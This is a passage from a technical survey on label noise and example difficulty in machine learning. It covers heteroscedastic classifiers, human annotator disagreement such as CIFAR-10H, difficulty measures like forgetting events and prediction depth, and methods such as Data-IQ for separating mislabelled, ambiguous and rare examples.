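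On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 network reached 76.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 78.7% when label noise was modelled as independent and 79.3% when it was modelled as correlated. On WebVision, whose labels come automatically from text near images on the web, the figures were 76.1%, 76.2% and 76.6%. The total gain was only about a fifth as large on WebVision, even though its labels are noisier and a model of label noise would be expected to help more there. The WebVision experiments used a different network, which may account for some of the gap.

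### Scaling to very many classes

A covariance matrix for 21,843 classes has 477 million entries for each image. The 2021 method approximates it with a much narrower matrix, but predicting even the narrower matrix from the image would take more than 2.2 billion extra parameters. A simpler version, in which all images share most of the matrix, needs 44.8 million.

*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by adding the noise to the features from which the last layer computes the scores. The last layer turns this into correlated noise in the scores. A ResNet-152 has 2,048 of these features however many classes there are. On ImageNet-21k, adding noise to the features increased the network's parameter count by 8%, compared with 88% for adding it to the scores. The network also learns its temperature during training, so nobody has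 to tune it.

The table shows how often the top-scoring class was correct, in percent. JFT-300M is a Google collection of over 300 million images, and ViT-L/32 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary classifier | Noise on scores | Noise on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M, ResNet-152 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| JFT-300M, ViT-L/32 | 46.8 | 48.4 | 49.8 |
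| ImageNet-21k, ResNet-152 | 46.1 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-21k, ViT-L/32 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

On ImageNet-21k, adding noise to the features improved the ResNet by 2.5 percentage points but the transformer by only 0.2, although both learned from the same labels. The transformer's negative log-likelihood got slightly worse, rising from 5.72 to 5.78. The benefit evidently depends on the network as well as on the noise in the labels.

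### Newer applications and variants

Kondylatos and colleagues found the same dependence when they applied the 2020 method to satellite and weather data. Their table of results includes the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is a perfect score:

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Noise term, tuned τ |
|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| Landslides | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| Wildfire danger | 0.872 | 0.883 |
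| Volcanic activity, ResNet-18 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Volcanic activity, ResNet-50 | 0.437 | 0.518 |
| Volcanic activity, DenseNet121 | 0.359 | 0.468 |

On the volcano data, the noise term hurt one network and clearly helped two others, again with identical labels. The best temperature ranged from 0.2 to 5, so anyone using the method on a new task has to search for it.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig avoid random draws by replacing softmax with functions for which a formula gives the average probability almost exactly. On ImageNet, their method was at least as accurate as softmax with random draws. The time saved is modest for a large network, since a thousand draws add about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50, but greater for small ones. The formula uses only the variance of each score, so it leaves out correlations between classes.

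Collier and colleagues call the noise aleatoric because it represents randomness in the labels, whereas Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig group it with methods for epistemic uncertainty because it is a distribution over possible class probabilities. Training cannot show which interpretation is right, since the loss depends only on the average probability.

Xu and Fan skip the class scores and apply the Gaussian loss directly to the gap between a label, coded as 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. As in regression, the best variance is the noise variance plus the squared error. If the true probability of a class is p and the classifier predicts q, that is

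p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

If the true probability of a label is 0.7 and the classifier predicts 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.21, which can be calculated from the classifier's own output. If the classifier predicts 0.95 instead, the expected squared error is about 0.27, and the extra 0.06 comes from the classifier's mistake. An added output that predicts this error therefore provides new information mainly where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

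### Checking learned noise against human disagreement

A more direct check is to ask many people to label the same images. CIFAR-10H is the best-known dataset of this kind. *Angular Gap* (Peng, Islam and Tu, 2022) reports that 2,570 annotators made 511,400 judgements of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, an average of 51 per image, after practice rounds and with attention checks. If 70% of all possible annotators would call an image a cat, the share among 51 of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell an ambiguous image from a clear one.

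Answers from several people can replace single labels in training. If 36 people answer "cat" and 15 answer "dog", the target becomes 0.71 for cat and 0.29 for dog. Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who published CIFAR-10H in 2019, found that classifiers trained on single labels did not reproduce human uncertainty. Further training on the human answers brought the classifiers closer to that uncertainty, made them more accurate on unfamiliar images, and made them harder to fool with deliberately altered images.

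Peng and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to compare several scores for an image's difficulty with the share of annotators who chose the image's official label. The rank correlation was 0.27 for a classifier's highest probability and 0.26 for a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Their own score did best, at 0.38. People agree almost completely on most CIFAR-10 images, so one or two stray answers can change how the images rank, which limits how high these correlations can go. Even so, the results are weak evidence that a model's uncertainty matches human disagreement.

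None of those scores is a learned noise variance. To test one, researchers could train a classifier with a noise term on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, then compare its predicted variances with the spread of human answers for each image. They should compare images with similar mean scores, because otherwise the ordinary class probabilities could produce a correlation even if the noise term contributed nothing.

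Human disagreement is also the wrong measure of label noise for some tasks. In the wildfire data, the labels are noisy because whether a fire starts is partly chance, and asking 50 people to look at the weather records would not measure that. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. If they all mistake a wolf for a husky, their disagreement is zero.

### What a single label cannot reveal

Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that disagreement between annotators, which she called human label variation, is often a real feature of the task rather than an error to remove. A model trained on one label per example cannot distinguish genuine disagreement from labeling errors.

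*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) treats an observed label as a random draw that depends on the input and the true class. Suppose that among images that look like x, a share t are really cats, and that annotators record the wrong animal with probability e. The probability that the label is "cat" is then

t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

Very different situations give the same result:

| Share that are really cats, t | Annotators' error rate, e | Probability of the label "cat" |
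|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the top row, every image is a cat and the annotators are careless. In the bottom row, the annotators make no mistakes, but the animal can't be identified with certainty from the image. A classifier that predicts 0.70 is perfectly calibrated to the labels in all three rows, and more data of the same kind won't help tell the rows apart. Adding a noise term doesn't help either, because the loss still depends only on the probability of the observed label.

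The problem is worse for an image with few similar examples. If the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the label is "dog", the loss is 3.0 whether the annotator made a mistake, the image is ambiguous or the classifier is wrong about an unusual dog. A higher predicted variance lowers the loss in each case. If the network memorises the label, its predicted noise can instead shrink to zero, as with variance overfitting in regression.

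*Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows how a related method can fail to distinguish unusual examples from ambiguous ones. For a simple two-class model, the paper proves that variational learning, a way to train Bayesian networks, is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. Each label changes by the difference between the probability at the mean score and the average probability over random scores. In the cat example with a variance of 16, that difference is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. It tends to be large when the mean score is close to the boundary between the classes, as for an ambiguous image, or when the example's features are unusual.

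*Decomposing A Neural Learner* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate how reliable each label is, and models predictable and unpredictable labels as separate components. But such a model still needs some assumption about how errors arise, because the labels alone are consistent with every row of the table.

Repeated labels solve part of the problem. If one annotator made a mistake, 50 others will probably say "cat", whereas they will continue to disagree about an ambiguous image. But if each annotator independently makes a mistake 30% of the time, the answers will split 70 to 30 in both the top and bottom rows of the table. Telling the two cases apart requires either a known error rate for the annotators or more reliable labels, such as biopsy results for a set of skin photographs.

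## How the difficulty of a single example is measured

The loss on one example is a poor measure of its difficulty. A network can classify a hard image correctly by chance, and a large network ends training with almost no loss on any training example, even those that took a long time to learn. Researchers have therefore proposed many other measures, most of them for image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) describes three views of difficulty. In the statistical view, an example is hard if models often get it wrong. In the learning view, it is hard if a network takes a long time to learn it. In the computational view, it is hard if a trained network needs many layers to reach its answer.

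### How often other models get it right

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, defined the consistency score. It starts from the chance that a model gets an example right without having trained on it:

C_n(x, y) = probability that a model trained on n examples, not including (x, y), predicts y

The score is the average of C_n over training sets of different sizes. A typical photograph of a chair scores high, because even a small training set contains similar chairs, while a photograph of an iron throne scores low. For some images, C_n stays below chance even with 90% of the training data, because the regular pattern leads models to the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who learn the past-tense rule and start saying "goed".

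Computing the score separately for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require training more than two trillion models. But a model trained on a random subset can be used to score every image outside it, which cut the number to 2,000 for each size of training set. For ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues used only one size, 70% of the data, and still had to train 2,000 networks.

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang's memorization score uses the same kind of experiment. It is the drop in accuracy on an example when that example is left out of training. If models get an image right 99% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorization score is 0.79.

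Agreement within an ensemble takes much less computation to measure. It is the share of models that predict the most common class, which Baldock and colleagues call the consensus class. If 18 of 20 models predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the agreement is 0.9 whatever the label, even though only 10% of the models are right if the label is "dog". Unlike agreement, the consistency score rates an image together with its label, so changing the label of a clear cat photograph to "dog" would take its consistency score from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and leave the agreement almost unchanged. Agreement also has the same weakness as an ensemble's spread in regression, because a mistake that all the models share looks like certainty.

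Jiang and colleagues note that their definition also works with other losses. With squared error and enough targets to average over, it would estimate the expected squared error at an input, which includes both noise and the model's own error.

### What happens during training

Learning measures use the network's predictions at several points in training, usually after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The main ones are:

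- Iteration learned is the point from which the network gets the example right and never gets it wrong again.
- Forgetting events are the times the network goes from right to wrong on the example.
- Early error size, or EL2N, is the length of the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label, taken early in training. The label counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.
- Confidence and variability are the mean and standard deviation, over epochs, of the probability given to the true label. Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced this pair in 2020 as dataset cartography, which plots each example on a map with the two as axes.

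The table applies these to three invented images in a problem with two classes, where a probability above 0.5 means a correct answer.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label, epochs 1 to 6 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Epoch learned | 1 | 5 | Never |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error size at epoch 2 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
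| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Variability | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Image 3 has no forgetting events because the network never learned it. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the measure, ranks such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. Variability has a similar problem because it is low for both the easiest image and the hardest, and only confidence distinguishes them.

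Checking every example after every update would take too long, so Toneva and colleagues checked each one only when it came up in a training batch. This can miss forgetting events but needs just one training run. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network either forgot each example with a changed label at least once or never learned it.

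An example's difficulty can be measured by the size of the network's error on it early in training, which makes most of the training unnecessary. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) starts with the size of the gradient that an example produces, which limits how much a single training step on that example can change the loss on any other. After a few epochs, the error size is a good approximation to the gradient size and is easier to compute. The paper averages the error size over ten runs because scores from a single network worked less well. Removing the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores did not reduce the accuracy of networks trained on the rest. Scores from untrained networks do not perform well. The paper first reported that gradient sizes worked even before any training, but that result came from a software bug and was later corrected.

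Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, use pixel gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the score of the image's class. They compute these gradients at several saved stages of training, measure how much each pixel's gradient varies between stages, average over the pixels, and compare the result with other images of the same class. Three saved stages were enough for a stable ranking. The measure also works on new images, because the predicted class can replace the true label.

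Using early stages of training to find hard images would reverse the ranking, though. When Agarwal and colleagues used only the first three epochs, test images with high variance had lower error rates than the rest, but when they used the last three, those with high variance had higher error rates. They attribute this to easy examples driving the early updates and hard examples driving the late ones.

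Learning measures also depend on the optimiser. Jiang and colleagues found that in the early epochs, models trained with ordinary gradient descent barely learned the images with the lowest consistency scores. Models trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, learned easy and hard images at more similar speeds.

### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which nearest-neighbour classifiers on a network's hidden layers all agree with its final answer. Baldock and colleagues compute it as follows:

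1. Run the training examples through a trained network and record their features at a series of layers. The raw input counts as layer 0, and the output probabilities are the last layer.
2. Run the input of interest through the network. At each layer, find the 30 training examples with the most similar features and take their most common label as that layer's answer.
3. Find the earliest layer from which every answer, through to the last layer, matches the network's own prediction.

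Suppose the answers at layers 0 to 5 are "dog", "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "cat", and the network predicts "cat". The prediction depth is 3. The "cat" at layer 1 does not count because the answer at layer 2 is "dog".

The definition uses the network's prediction rather than the true label, so it works on new inputs. Computing the depth requires only one network and a search through the training set at each layer. An image can have different depths when it is in the training set and when it is held out. Baldock and colleagues use the two depths to distinguish four kinds of difficulty, described in the next section.

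An example's measured depth depends on the type of classifier used at each layer. Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, but in one network it could separate the whole training set after the first convolution, so it would have given almost every training image a very low depth. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses 25 neighbours and looks for the earliest layer that gives the correct class. This version needs the true label, and its depths are not comparable with the original ones.

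Baldock and colleagues tested the measure with two convolutional architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and a plain network with seven hidden layers. They used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). For each dataset and architecture, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the training images, so that every image was held out about 25 times. They also trained 25 networks per dataset and architecture on all the training images, bringing the total to 3,300.

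Average depth matched the apparent difficulty of the datasets, with Fashion MNIST the shallowest and CIFAR-100 the deepest. The researchers then plotted each held-out image's average depth against the agreement among the networks that had not trained on it. The images lay above a line that sloped downwards as depth increased. Nearly all the networks agreed on images with a low depth, but they might or might not agree on those with a high depth.

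The same line also limits how often the networks are right. If the line is at 0.8 for some depth, at least 80% of the networks give the same answer for an example at that depth. At least 80% of them are therefore right if that answer is correct, and at most 20% are right if it is wrong. A low depth thus suggests that the networks agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. The line is an empirical pattern, and its slope changes with the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the measured agreement is slightly too high because they used the same networks to choose the consensus class and to measure agreement with it.

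In a separate test, Baldock and colleagues used the networks trained on all the data. They took each test image's depth from one network and measured the agreement among the other 24. Images with greater depth in the one network had lower average agreement among the others. This is their most useful result in practice, because one network gave information that would normally require an ensemble. However, the figures are averages over all the images at each depth, so they do not measure how well depth predicts agreement for a particular image.

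It is also unclear how much information depth provides beyond the network's ordinary output. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, average depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. The ResNet-18 models reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for one of the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained, so the exact relationship between depth and agreement may differ in better models.

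### Sensitivity to small changes

Another way to use a single network is to add a little random noise to an input and see whether the prediction changes. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, do this several times for each input. Where f(x) is the list of predicted probabilities and x₁ to x_L are the altered copies,

difficulty = 1 − average similarity between f(x) and f(x₁), …, f(x_L)

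This takes L extra passes through the network and needs no label. To check the method, they sorted ImageNet photographs into groups by difficulty and recorded where the network ranked the true class. For all four networks they plotted, the true class generally ranked lower in the harder groups. The method will wrongly count an image as easy if the network makes the same mistake with and without the noise.

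### A score for boosted trees

Layer-based measures don't apply to gradient-boosted trees, which are among the strongest models for tabular data. These models add small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors. *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) measures an example's difficulty from how its prediction changes as trees are added.

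Suppose a model predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan, with positive outputs meaning "yes". After each of the first six trees, its running totals for two borrowers are:

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Tree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Borrower 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The prediction for borrower 1 settles smoothly, while the one for borrower 2 changes sign four times. The method summarizes each sequence in a few numbers, including its standard deviation, the number of sign changes, the longest run in one direction, and the slopes at the start and end. A small regression model learns to predict the squared error from these numbers, using labelled examples that the trees did not train on. The method then converts the predicted error to a rank between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 means the predicted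 error is at least as high as for 90% of those labelled examples.

Lavi and colleagues tested the score on nine classification and ten regression datasets. The table gives the average rank correlation between difficulty and actual error on held-out data, alongside the correlation for the best of the other measures they tried.

| Task | Trees | Boosted-tree score | Best other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
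| Classification | 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Classification | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Regression | 100 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

For regression, the variance of predictions in a random forest did better. The classification results look very strong, but they call for caution for two reasons. The default settings appear to add a second sequence, the model's error after each tree, which requires the true label. If the test scores included this sequence, part of the correlation was there by construction. The researchers also do not list the classifier's own confidence as a comparison. When a two-class classifier is right, its squared error is (1 − confidence)², so for an accurate classifier, ranking examples by confidence alone would put most of them in the right order.

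Lavi and colleagues' score combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as a variance head does, because overlapping classes and too little data can both make a sequence unstable. The researchers do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and they report that the score works poorly when labels are wrong at random.

### Item response theory

Test designers have a much older method for measuring difficulty. Suppose 60% of the people who tried each of two exam questions got it right, but only the weakest students tried one of them. That question is the easier of the two, though the percentages do not show it. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test takers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

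probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = θ − b

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. If ability is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if ability is lower by 2, it is 0.12. Researchers use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty does not change these probabilities, so researchers fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

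A common extension uses z = a(θ − b), where a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. A negative a means stronger test takers do worse on it, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

In machine learning, the test takers are usually models. The method needs graded answers from many of them, and it cannot rate a new question until some have answered it. The resulting difficulty ratings may not match human opinion. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared them with human ratings of test questions, such as experts' judgements of easy, medium or hard, and found little or no positive correlation on most datasets.

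The models' answers are noisy too. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 language models the same questions while varying the wording and the order of the answer options. A question's difficulty, measured with a single version of the prompt, had a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model, meaning that at most 65% of the differences in difficulty between questions would reappear under another version.

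When a model's answers to the same problem vary, the measured difficulty also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 19% chance of failing all 32 attempts, which would make the problem look impossible. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that most of the apparent disagreement between separately trained models about which problems were hard came from this sampling noise. With 32 attempts per problem, retesting the same model produced about 81% as much disagreement as training a new one.

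### Labels and cost

A measure that needs the true label can help clean or select training data, but it can't be used to set the confidence of a prediction on a new input. The table shows which measures can be used on new inputs.

| Measure | Main cost | Needs the true label | Works on new, unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | Thousands of models | Yes | No |
| Ensemble agreement | Several models | No | Yes |
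| Iteration learned | One run with saved predictions | Not if the final prediction replaces it | Yes, with saved models |
| Forgetting events | One full run | Yes | No |
| Early error size | About ten short runs | Yes | No |
| Confidence and variability | One full run | Yes | No |
| Variance of gradients | One run, at least three saved models | Not if the predicted class replaces it | Yes |
| Prediction depth | One model and a neighbour search at each layer | No | Yes |
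| Sensitivity to noise | One model, several passes per input | No | Yes |
| Boosted-tree score | One boosted model and some labelled held-out data | Only for the sequence of errors | Yes, without that sequence |
| Item response theory | Answers from many models or people | Yes | No |

One way to avoid the problem is to train another model to predict a label-based measure from the input, as the boosted-tree score does with squared error.

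### How well the measures agree

Most of these measures change when the same network trains again from different starting weights. Li and Ni estimated the reliability of two of them from eight runs on CIFAR-100. A single run had a reliability of 0.58 for early error size and 0.84 for variability. Averaging K runs raises a reliability of ρ to

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

so early error size needs about four runs to match one run of variability. With the ten runs that Paul and colleagues used, it would reach 0.93.

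Even a reliable average can leave the ranking of individual examples uncertain. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.976 between forgetting counts summed over two separate sets of five runs. Kwok and colleagues also compared sets of five runs, for a range of measures on CIFAR-10, and recorded how far each image moved in the ranking. The median change was 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the measure, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. When they split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of them moved from one half to the other. Five runs are therefore enough to compare large groups of images, but often too few to tell whether one image is harder than another.

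Run-to-run noise also makes different measures seem less correlated than they are. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.64 between early error size in one run and variability in another. After correcting for the noise, they estimated 0.88, and other correction methods gave between 0.89 and 0.98. Taking both measures from the same run inflates the correlation, because they share some of that run's noise.

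Kwok and colleagues averaged each measure over 40 runs to reduce this noise. Nearly all the correlations between measures were then high, and the weakest were above 0.6. About 85% of the variation lay along a single direction to which all the measures contributed almost equally, which suggests that they mostly capture one shared kind of difficulty. Jiang and colleagues also found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the consistency score and the average probability of the true label during training, so one training run can largely replace thousands. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.78 between early error size and the memorization score.

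This agreement has limits. Kwok and colleagues scored only training examples and left out prediction depth. They suspect that a second kind of difficulty appears when an example is held out, which would fit the differences Baldock and colleagues found between an image's two prediction depths. Toneva and colleagues also found only a moderate rank correlation, 0.56, between how late the network first got an image right and how often it forgot that image.

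How well difficulty scores agree across architectures depends on how similar the architectures are. The consistency scores that Jiang and colleagues computed with one convolutional network had rank correlations above 0.91 with those from three others. For prediction depth, the two convolutional networks agreed better with each other than VGG-16 did with the plain network. Paul and colleagues concluded that the ranking of examples by error size early in training is a property of the dataset, because scores from one architecture also worked for choosing training data for another. Kwok and colleagues, however, found statistically significant differences between architectures for many individual images. These findings can be compatible because choosing half a dataset requires only a rough ranking.

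Even when networks agree on which images are hard, people may find different ones hard. When Peng and colleagues compared measures of difficulty with human labels, the rank correlation was 0.32 for the consistency score, 0.29 for prediction depth and 0.26 for forgetting events.

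## Why mislabelled, ambiguous and rare examples need separating

A photograph can be hard for an age-estimation network because someone recorded the wrong age, because the picture is too blurred to judge, or because the training set contains few people who look like that. These cases could all get the same difficulty score, but a wrong label needs correcting, a blurred picture will stay uncertain, and an unusual face is a reason to collect more photographs like it.

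A mean-variance network also describes each of these photographs with one number, the predicted variance, and a high variance reduces an example's weight in training. In an appendix to their paper on prediction depth, Baldock and colleagues write that it "seems highly likely" that such models will give less weight to rare subgroups. This remains a conjecture because their experiments used ordinary classifiers with no variance head.

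Suppose a dataset has 990 common examples with a predicted variance of 0.01 and 10 rare ones with a predicted variance of 1, nearly all of it from the network's own errors. Dividing by the variance gives each common example a weight of 100 and each rare one a weight of 1, so the rare examples make up 1% of the data but only 0.01% of the total weight. Such a low weight would be helpful if the ten examples were mislabelled, but harmful if they were the only photographs of very old people.

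### Two prediction depths and four kinds of example

Baldock and colleagues propose describing difficulty with two numbers instead of one. Both are prediction depths, meaning the layer from which nearest-neighbour classifiers agree with the network's final answer. One is an image's average depth in networks that did not train on it, which reflects how hard it is to make a prediction. The other is its average depth in networks that did, which reflects how hard it is to connect the image with others of its labelled class. High and low values of each give four extreme kinds of example, shown here with the birds in CIFAR-10:

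| Kind | Depth when held out | Depth in training | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds flying against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare types of bird |

A mislabelled image usually looks like a class other than its label. If a clear photograph of a cat is labelled "bird", a network that has not trained on it settles on "cat" in an early layer. A network that has trained on it must predict "bird", but its early layers still group the image with cats, so the prediction changes to "bird" in a late layer. Baldock and colleagues saw this when they randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. Networks placed images with changed labels in their original classes both early in training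 and in the early layers of the trained network.

But a correctly labelled bird against a blue sky ends up in the same group, so a filter that removes the whole group would remove unusual birds along with the wrong labels. The ambiguous group also mixes blurred photographs with rare types of bird. So even two depths do not separate noise from rarity, the distinction that matters for the conjecture. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge this and call handling label noise without bias against rare subgroups an open challenge. They suggest that uncertainty models could also estimate where each training example lies on the two axes, but they did not build such a model.

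### A middle layer that beats the full network

When an image is ambiguous unless its label is given, the network's early layers place it in the right class with moderate confidence, and later layers move it to a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted this description and found that the full network classified 25% of them correctly, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on its fourth layer classified 98% correctly.

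Much of this gain probably comes from the choice of images. A network that has fitted its training data gives each training image its labelled class, so a low depth in training means that the image's neighbours already had the right label in the early layers. A high depth when the image is held out means that the answer changed late. Choosing images with both properties is therefore close to choosing images that the early layers get right and the later layers get wrong.

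The training depth also depends on the label, so nobody can compute it for a new, unlabelled image. The network contained the information needed to classify these images correctly, but a deployed system could not determine when to rely on the middle layer. The 100 images are only 0.2% of the 50,000 in the training set.

### What each cause calls for

The treatment depends on the cause of the difficulty:

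| Cause | What to do | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Correct the label or remove the example | Low until corrected |
| Unclear or incomplete input | Accept the uncertainty or record better inputs | Disputed |
| Rare but valid example | Collect more like it | Full |

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give ambiguous examples. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, recommend larger weights for both ambiguous and rare examples. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, found that removing ambiguous patients from the training data improved a prostate cancer model trained on American patients and tested on British ones, and also one trained and tested the other way round.

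### Classes that are noisy, rare or both

Cao and colleagues looked for a treatment that would suit all three causes, because the training loss does not distinguish them. In a noisy and imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, correctly labelled images from rare classes tended to have large losses, much like mislabelled images from common classes. But all three kinds of example benefit from stronger regularisation, which keeps the network from bending its predictions to fit individual labels. Their method therefore leaves every example's loss at full weight and varies the strength of the regularisation:

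strength ∝ uncertainty^(3/5) / frequency^(2/5)

A class that is ten times rarer gets 2.5 times the regularisation, one with four times the uncertainty gets 2.3 times, and one with both gets 5.8 times. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers train a first network on half the data and measure its error rate for each class on the other half. Like a learned variance, this error rate mixes label noise with the network's own failures, but this does less harm here because both are reasons to regularise more.

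The experiments tested the method on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, both with 40% of the labels swapped between cats and dogs and between trucks and cars. In version A, these noisy classes were ten times rarer than the others, while in version B the clean classes were the rare ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | A: noisy and rare | A: clean and common | B: noisy and common | B: clean and rare |
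|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.9 | 94.4 | 59.9 | 65.2 |
| Removing suspected label errors (INCV) | 48.9 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 63.7 |
| Learning a weight from each example's loss (MW-Net) | 55.4 | 91.7 | 71.4 | 67.7 |
| Adaptive regularisation | 63.5 | 94.3 | 76.1 | 72.1 |

Removing suspected errors helped the noisy classes in version B but hurt them in version A, where they were also rare. Only 19.2% of the examples that INCV removed in version A were mislabelled. In version B, it removed 34.1% of the examples from the clean, rare classes. When those classes were a hundred times rarer than the noisy ones, removal cut accuracy on them from 7.9% to 2.1%, whereas adaptive regularisation raised it to 26.1%. This is strong evidence that mistaking rarity for noise can harm rare examples. But INCV selects examples partly by their training losses, so the experiment does not show that a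 learned variance would do the same.

The method also worked on real data, raising accuracy from 62.5% to 75.5% on images of 50 classes collected from the web. Its main limitation is that it estimates noise and rarity for whole classes, so it would not detect that ostriches are rare within the class of birds. The formula also assumes that the true function bends about equally everywhere. If a rare group follows a complicated pattern, the extra regularisation could smooth that pattern away.

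### Similar patients with different outcomes

Data-IQ, which Seedat, Bica and colleagues tested mainly on medical records, sorts the examples in a dataset into three groups. At several points in training, it records p, the probability that the model gives to the patient's actual outcome. It then averages p over those points to get the confidence, and averages p(1 − p) over them to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

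Dataset cartography, described in the previous section, uses the variability of p instead. That can miss an ambiguous patient, as three invented cases with a constant p show:

| p throughout training | Confidence | Average of p(1 − p) | Variability | Data-IQ group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | Easy |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Ambiguous |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | Hard |

In the prostate cancer data, the easy group contained severely ill patients who died and less severely ill patients who survived. The hard group contained severely ill patients who survived and less severely ill patients who died, and the ambiguous group contained patients with similar records but different outcomes. On a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, adding informative features reduced the share of ambiguous patients. Adding more patients did not have the same effect and could even increase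 that share, as expected if the records lack the information that separates the outcomes.

The researchers also tried to improve accuracy on the ambiguous group by emphasising hard examples. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives accuracy on the ambiguous group.

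| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO with Data-IQ groups | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.538 |
| Covid-19 | 0.629 | 0.633 | 0.477 |
| Hospital patients | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.521 |
| Fetal monitoring | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.698 |

On the first three datasets, Group DRO made almost no difference and Just Train Twice made performance much worse, which fits the view that these patients' outcomes are largely unpredictable from their records. On the fetal data, both methods raised accuracy by more than 12 percentage points, so the original model had failed to learn many of the examples that Data-IQ labelled ambiguous. This can happen because p comes from the model, which may give p = 0.5 for a clear pattern it has not learned.

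Data-IQ also has no group for rare patients. If the model confidently predicts the usual outcome for a patient with an unusual condition, Data-IQ places that patient in the hard group, along with any mislabelled patients. For a new patient whose outcome is unknown, the method can recognise ambiguity but cannot reliably tell easy from hard, because the two groups have similar features.

### Whether difficulty measures identify the cause

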